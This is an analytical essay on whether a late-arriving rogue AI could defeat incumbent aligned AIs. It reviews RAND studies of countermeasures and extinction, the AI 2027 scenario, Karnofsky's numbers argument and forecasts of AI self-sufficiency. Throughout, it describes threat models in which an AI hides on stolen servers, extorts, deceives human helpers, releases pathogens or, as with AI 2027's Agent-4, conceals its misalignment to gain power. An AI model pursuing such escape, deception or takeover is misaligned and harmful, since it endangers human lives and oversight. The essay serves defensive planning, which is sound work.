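Defenders who correctly blame an AI for an attack must still stop it. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could perhaps take alone and at short notice. They are meant for an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer also supposed that such an AI might survive without human maintenance, which is far more than a late rogue AI could do at the start.

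Nuclear explosions in space would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much damage they would do, because buildings and protective features in modern devices weaken the effect, and large data centers may have especially good shielding. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people would need to keep fighting. Unless other nuclear powers were warned and credibly reassured, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike to them, and they might fire back.

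Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has no single off switch, because its traffic runs through more than 1,000 points where networks connect, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private connections. The United States would need to control many organizations at once, including foreign ones. Switching off the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more practical, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A successful shutdown would disrupt hospitals, finance and public safety. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find it, and they would have to coordinate the search without the internet.

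Vermeer considered two kinds of specialized AI for responding to a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Neither exists, and either might get out of control. The rogue AI could exploit a kill switch built into the vermin, and a hunter under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits. But the hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to get its computing power from machines it had broken into.

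Vermeer thought specialized AI was more likely to work than the other two options, but he considered none of the three reliable. He suggested combining them and using the pulse only as a last resort, but doubted that even this would be enough. He thought governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

The third option looks much better when aligned AIs are already established. Vermeer was unsure whether anyone could build a hunter that was both capable and controllable, but incumbents with 99% of the world's resources would already have capable AIs they trusted. They would still have to get permission to search other people's computers, or break the law.

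Vermeer also deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data center, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he expected these to be critical to an overall strategy. Where authorities could identify specific targets, he thought cutting their power would probably be better than using a pulse. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, whereas a late rogue AI begins with very little.

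### Catching the AI before it spreads

A victim can take local measures against an AI once it knows where the AI is, even if it doesn't know the AI's identity. Hugging Face expelled its attackers before it knew whose agents they were. A victim can therefore respond within days even if a public accusation takes months. But removing an AI from one network doesn't stop it from attacking another, so the incumbents have to find its copies faster than it makes new ones.

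If the number of copies doubles every week, the incumbents must remove more than half of them each week to reduce the total. Starting with 1,000 copies, they would need about 31 weeks if they removed 60% after each doubling, but only about five weeks if they removed 90%. If they removed 40%, the AI would keep growing. During a delay of 25 days, the time the FBI took to name a culprit in the Sony case, 100 copies would become almost 1,200. In practice the AI might grow more slowly, since it would have to find new machines and avoid notice.

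Premise 3 of the bypass argument is that the incumbents can neither deter the AI nor catch it between attempts. The difficulty of tracing attacks supports the claim about deterrence, because an AI that can shift the blame has less reason to fear punishment. It does not weaken deterrence by denial, which doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. An AI that attempts extortion must also give up some anonymity, because its victims have to know whose demands to meet.

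Defenders are more likely to notice a failed hack than a failed biological attack, so a rogue AI might be able to keep attempting biological attacks for longer. Suppose it made one attempt a month, each with a 1% chance of success, and stayed hidden for as long as investigators took to name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, which was nearly seven years. It would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

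Premise 3 is therefore doubtful while the AI is still stealing money and computing power. It is much more plausible once the AI has enough of both and can work quietly on a pathogen. The incumbents would do best to treat even minor thefts of computing power as possible signs of a rogue AI, and to trace them before the AI reaches that point.

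## From mass casualties to defeating the incumbents

Suppose a late rogue AI stays hidden long enough to make a pathogen, then releases it and kills a great many people. Premise 4 of the bypass argument is that one such success is enough to achieve the AI's aim. That is true if the AI only wanted to kill those people. If it wants to kill everyone or rule the survivors, it still has much more to do, and the work gets harder once the people who run the power stations have died.

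### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. They didn't ask whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

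Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone. The world has over 12,000 warheads, which is too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The survivors might rebuild.

The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave about 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to kill them in some other way.

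Isolation matters far more than the last fraction of a percent of lethality. The figure of 800,000 survivors assumes that everyone catches the disease. If one person in ten avoided it, 800 million people would be left, a thousand times as many.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tons would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to produce that much without international monitors stopping it. If the gases cost $1,000 a ton, which is only a guess, 300 million tons would cost $300 billion, or 30,000 times the $10 million budget in earlier examples. Only an AI that already controlled a large chemical industry could try this.

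The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

1. The goal of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society began to collapse.

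A late rogue AI might have the goal from the start, and it could hire or deceive some helpers. But it would control few physical systems and depend on human labor for power and repairs. Vermeer thinks that someone could build an AI with all four of these traits, perhaps unintentionally. That is more plausible for an AI that companies and governments have put in charge of factories than for one hiding on stolen servers.

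### Surrender without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study had set too high a threshold. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could kill everyone by any method and as slowly as it liked. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three threats RAND studied.

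A commenter objected that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of causing extinction. That is a fair defense of the study, but the Observatory's question is more useful for assessing an AI that wants control, because such an AI only needs its opponents to give up.

The Rotterdam example fits a dominant AI much better than one that arrives late with few resources. When the Dutch surrendered, the German army had already overrun much of their country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht. The bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 civilians, or 0.09% of the population, which is about seven times the Dutch share. But Britain fought on because it still had a navy, an air force and a sea between itself and the German army. Surrender seems to depend less on how many people have died than on what the attacker can do next.

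A late rogue AI might be unable to follow up after releasing one pathogen. It would have no troops or officials to occupy and govern a city, and the incumbents would still hold nearly all the world's weapons and factories. An AI that already controlled the army and the police might need to kill very few people, if any, to take over.

The Observatory also suggests that an AI could manipulate people until they did not resist at all. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that people facing a superhuman persuader should have their own AI to check what they see and hear, even if it is slightly less capable than the persuader. With aligned AIs already established, the AI doing the checking would often be more capable than the persuader. The defense would still fail for people who ignored their AI's advice.

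### What a pandemic does to aligned AIs

A pandemic would not damage the aligned AIs' machines, but it would weaken them by killing the people who authorize their actions, supply their electricity and repair their hardware.

After mass casualties, the first problem could be who has authority over the aligned AIs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* assumes that every AI belongs to a human who is responsible for it. If that owner dies, an AI that acts only on instructions may stop working when people need it most, and the courts that could name a new owner may be closed. Governments and companies could prepare for this with little effort by writing down who takes over and what their AIs may do in the meantime. However, a rogue AI could exploit these instructions by posing as the surviving official whom the aligned AIs are supposed to obey.

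Electricity would fail quickly if everyone who runs the grid disappeared. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power plants would keep running. An engineer who has spent many months in power plant control rooms wrote it under the pen name Una to answer a reader's question.

| Type of plant | If the staff disappear without warning | If the staff have time to prepare |
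|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | 45 to 60 days, or perhaps six months at reduced power |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, until pipelines lose pressure | Uncertain, since most plants store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more, until the plant needs new fuel |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

The grid as a whole would fail sooner than its best plants, because nobody would be balancing supply and demand or disconnecting failed parts. Una expected most of the United States and Canada to be without power within 24 hours.

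These estimates are about two decades old, and coal then supplied half of America's electricity, far more than now. Aligned AIs could also take over some of the work. Una found that a typical coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, which an AI with access to the controls could often do. To push coal onto the conveyor, the AI would also need a bulldozer it could drive.

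Computers would keep running after the grid failed, but not for long. According to Practical Engineering (2022), a website about infrastructure, most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours, and data centers often have their own generators. A data center with two days of fuel would lose power on the third day unless someone delivered more. Small local grids would last longer. National Geographic reported that a well-designed one, with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, could keep supplying power with little human help. The incumbents could build such grids for their most important data centers before any attack.

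Chips would run out last. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that AI processors last about five to seven years, so aligned AIs that could secure electricity would have years to find a way to make or salvage more.

### How many people the machines need

A real pandemic would not kill everyone overnight, so it matters how many people could die before the data centers stopped. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's current AIs, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed. These people include miners, power workers and chip engineers as well as data center staff.

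Suppose the number is 40 million, or 0.5% of the world's population, and that a pandemic kills people at random. If it killed 15% of everyone, Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, 34 million of these workers would survive, and if it killed 90%, 4 million would. Even in the second case, aligned AIs could train people from among the almost 800 million other survivors. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the work. He hopes people would refuse to live like that, but survivors of a plague might well accept instructions from AIs that were on their side.

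By this crude measure, the incumbents would run short of people only if more than 99.5% died, but in practice they would struggle long before that. The survivors might be in the wrong places, and many would refuse to leave home while the disease was spreading. The incumbents would also lose some knowledge. Lee suggests that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact.

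The incumbents can therefore lower the risk by protecting a fairly small group. Respirators for 40 million workers would cost $1.2 billion at the $30 price assumed earlier, though their families would need protection too if the workers are to keep coming to work.

A late rogue AI depends on many of the same people. It could prepare a hidden site with solar panels and spare chips, but the incumbents could prepare thousands of such sites.

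### When AIs could live without people

If AIs no longer needed human labor, killing everyone would not cut off their electricity. In January 2026, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposed a demanding definition of self-sufficiency, under which a population of AIs is completely self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To do that, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings. They would also have to build new power stations and, as the old chips wore out, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make new chips.

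Cotra expects AIs to reach this point before they kill everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. AI Impacts makes a similar argument and adds that an AI could not safely rely on skills it had never tested. It would have to practice making chips and running a power grid, which people would notice much more easily than a hidden goal. The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term. As AI Impacts concedes, some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do the equivalent.

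A commenter complained that this argument overlooks obvious workarounds. For example, an AI might not need to make any chips for a long time. If it ran on 1,000 chips that lasted six years each, it would need fewer than 170 replacements a year, and abandoned data centers would contain millions of chips. With solar panels and a few capable robots to fetch parts and repair one another, it might last for decades. This requirement is much easier to meet than Cotra's, but still hard for an AI that has no robots. The incumbents' AIs could also salvage chips, and they would have far more robots to do it.

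Forecasts of full self-sufficiency differ enormously. Cotra and Lee gave these estimates in 2026:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate estimate | Less than 10% |
| Even odds | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No estimate | 10% to 20% |

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so they should become useful as AI improves. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. Human hands are very sensitive and heal when cut, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that breaks down every week is not worth buying. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a good prototype to produce the 100 million to a billion reliable robots that could replace people. He points to a company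 whose delivery robots already worked well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Cotra replies that automating chip production would be very profitable, and that very capable AIs might invent tiny self-replicating machines and skip humanoid robots.

Lee has the better evidence about how slowly robots have spread so far. But that evidence comes from a world without superhuman engineers, and a world full of aligned AIs might have millions.

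Both forecasts are about the world's AI industry, which in this scenario belongs to the incumbents. A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines "adequacy" in AI production as the point where machines could just barely keep the industry going by themselves. "Supremacy" comes much later, when production would rise if people stopped taking part, and AIs could easily take over the world if they wanted to. A late rogue AI would not gain these abilities just because the incumbents had them.

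The effect of killing everyone would depend on which side could keep running without people. If neither could, both would shut down. If only the incumbents could, the aligned AIs would keep running and could hunt the rogue AI. If both could, they would fight on with roughly the resources they had before, leaving the rogue AI outmatched 99 to 1. Killing everyone would defeat the incumbents only if the rogue AI alone could keep running without people. A newcomer with a small budget would then have to have built a way to do this before the richest organizations in the world did.

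The aligned AIs' survival would not make the human deaths any less bad. An AI that wanted human extinction would have achieved its aim in all four cases.

One way a rogue AI might get the labor it needs without building an industry is to take over other people's robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update may be enough to make millions of robots obey an enemy. They recommend making robots specialized and secure from the start, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Specialized robots would also be less useful to an AI that had to maintain an entire economy.

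The AI could instead use people. Cotra notes that if only a few thousand people were needed to sustain a population of AIs, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors would become very important. Paying 1,000 people $50,000 a year would cost $50 million, which a successful thief could afford. Lee doubts that so few would ever be enough to support a large AI civilization, because somebody has to be at each distant mine when a machine breaks down. The incumbents would still benefit from tracking how many people are needed, since premise 4 becomes more plausible as that number falls.

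### AI 2027 puts the factories first

The best-known story of an AI killing everyone with a pathogen is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Its attacker spends years preparing. An AI company builds a misaligned system called Agent-4 and keeps using it despite warning signs. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because it expects people to keep giving it more responsibility. It designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

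By the end of 2027, Agent-5 advises much of the US government and could plausibly attempt a coup. It holds back because people could probably still shut it down. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and investors spend trillions of dollars. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor. The successor has no rival and controls so many institutions that few people would resist it.

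This AI doesn't release its pathogens until mid-2030. Drones then kill the few survivors, who are in bunkers and on submarines. This order fits the RAND study well, since the AI has human help, control of physical systems and an economy that runs without people before it kills anyone. In AI 2027, the preparation is easy because people wanted to build the robots anyway.

A late rogue AI has none of this. With $10 million it could buy 500 robots at $20,000 each, as many as the factories in the scenario make in about 22 minutes. If those robots could double their number every year, about as fast as AI 2027 expects a fully automated economy to grow, they would need more than 14 years to reach 10 million. By then the AI's first chips and their replacements would have worn out. It would also have to hide a growing industry from aligned AIs, whereas governments in the scenario waive regulations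 to help theirs grow.

AI 2027 is a story and does not prove that a real AI would wait. It compares predicting such an AI's plans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The attacker in the scenario is an incumbent that people wrongly trust, so the scenario is a strong reason to make sure established AIs are aligned but a weak reason to expect a newcomer to win with a pathogen alone.

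### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's case in *AI could defeat all of us combined* depends on how many AIs there could be. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run a copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the AI could therefore run around 300 million copies for a year. That would be roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to buy more chips and run still more copies.

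Karnofsky considers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He thinks that so many AIs would probably manage to set up a safe "headquarters", for example on property that human allies had bought for them, where they could do research and build robots and weapons. He also doubts that a balance of power among companies and governments would help if the AIs all cooperated against humanity. In his view, the outcome would depend on how the AIs compare with humans in "total number and resources".

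In this example, a late rogue AI with 1% of the computing power could run about 3 million copies, but aligned AIs with the other 99% could run about 300 million.

Karnofsky writes that if people had deliberately kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, with only a few AIs running, there would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from Carl Shulman. A single AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and rent more computers, while appearing to be an ordinary financial firm. A late rogue AI would be in a similar situation, but the scenario depends on plenty of computing power being available and few other AIs competing for it. Once aligned AIs are everywhere, they already use most of the computers and can watch the rest for intruders. The rogue AI could still start on poorly protected machines.

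### How much harm each aim requires

A rogue AI doesn't need to harm anyone to survive. Karnofsky suggests that people might hesitate to attack an AI headquarters with enough weapons, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. The AI would have to build those weapons before the incumbents found it, so staying hidden looks safer. Extortion depends more on fear of further attacks than on damage already done.

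One successful attack may be enough for an AI that wants destruction. A pathogen could kill millions of people even if the incumbents kept nearly all their machines and caught the AI within a week. Premise 4 is therefore true for an AI that would be satisfied with mass death. Extinction is much harder to achieve, because the survival of a few isolated communities would prevent it. The AI would have to find those communities after the attack, while aligned AIs were protecting them.

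A weak AI might kill billions of people without getting any closer to lasting control, which a dominant AI might gain without killing anyone. To gain that control, an AI has to stop both the incumbents and their machines from resisting, and then replace the workers it has killed or driven away.

| Aim | Harm the AI must do | Could one cheap attack be enough? | What else the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
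| Survival | None | An attack is unnecessary and would draw attention | Hidden computers, power and spare parts |
| Extortion | Enough to make its threat believable | Possibly, if it asks for little | A way to strike again and a believable promise to stop |
| Mass death | Millions of deaths or more | Yes, if a pathogen spreads widely | Nothing afterward |
| Human extinction | The death of everyone, including isolated communities | Very unlikely | Machines that can find survivors and run without human labor |
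| Lasting control | Enough to stop people and aligned AIs from resisting, whatever the death toll | Almost certainly not | Its own industry, or many people and robots that obey it |
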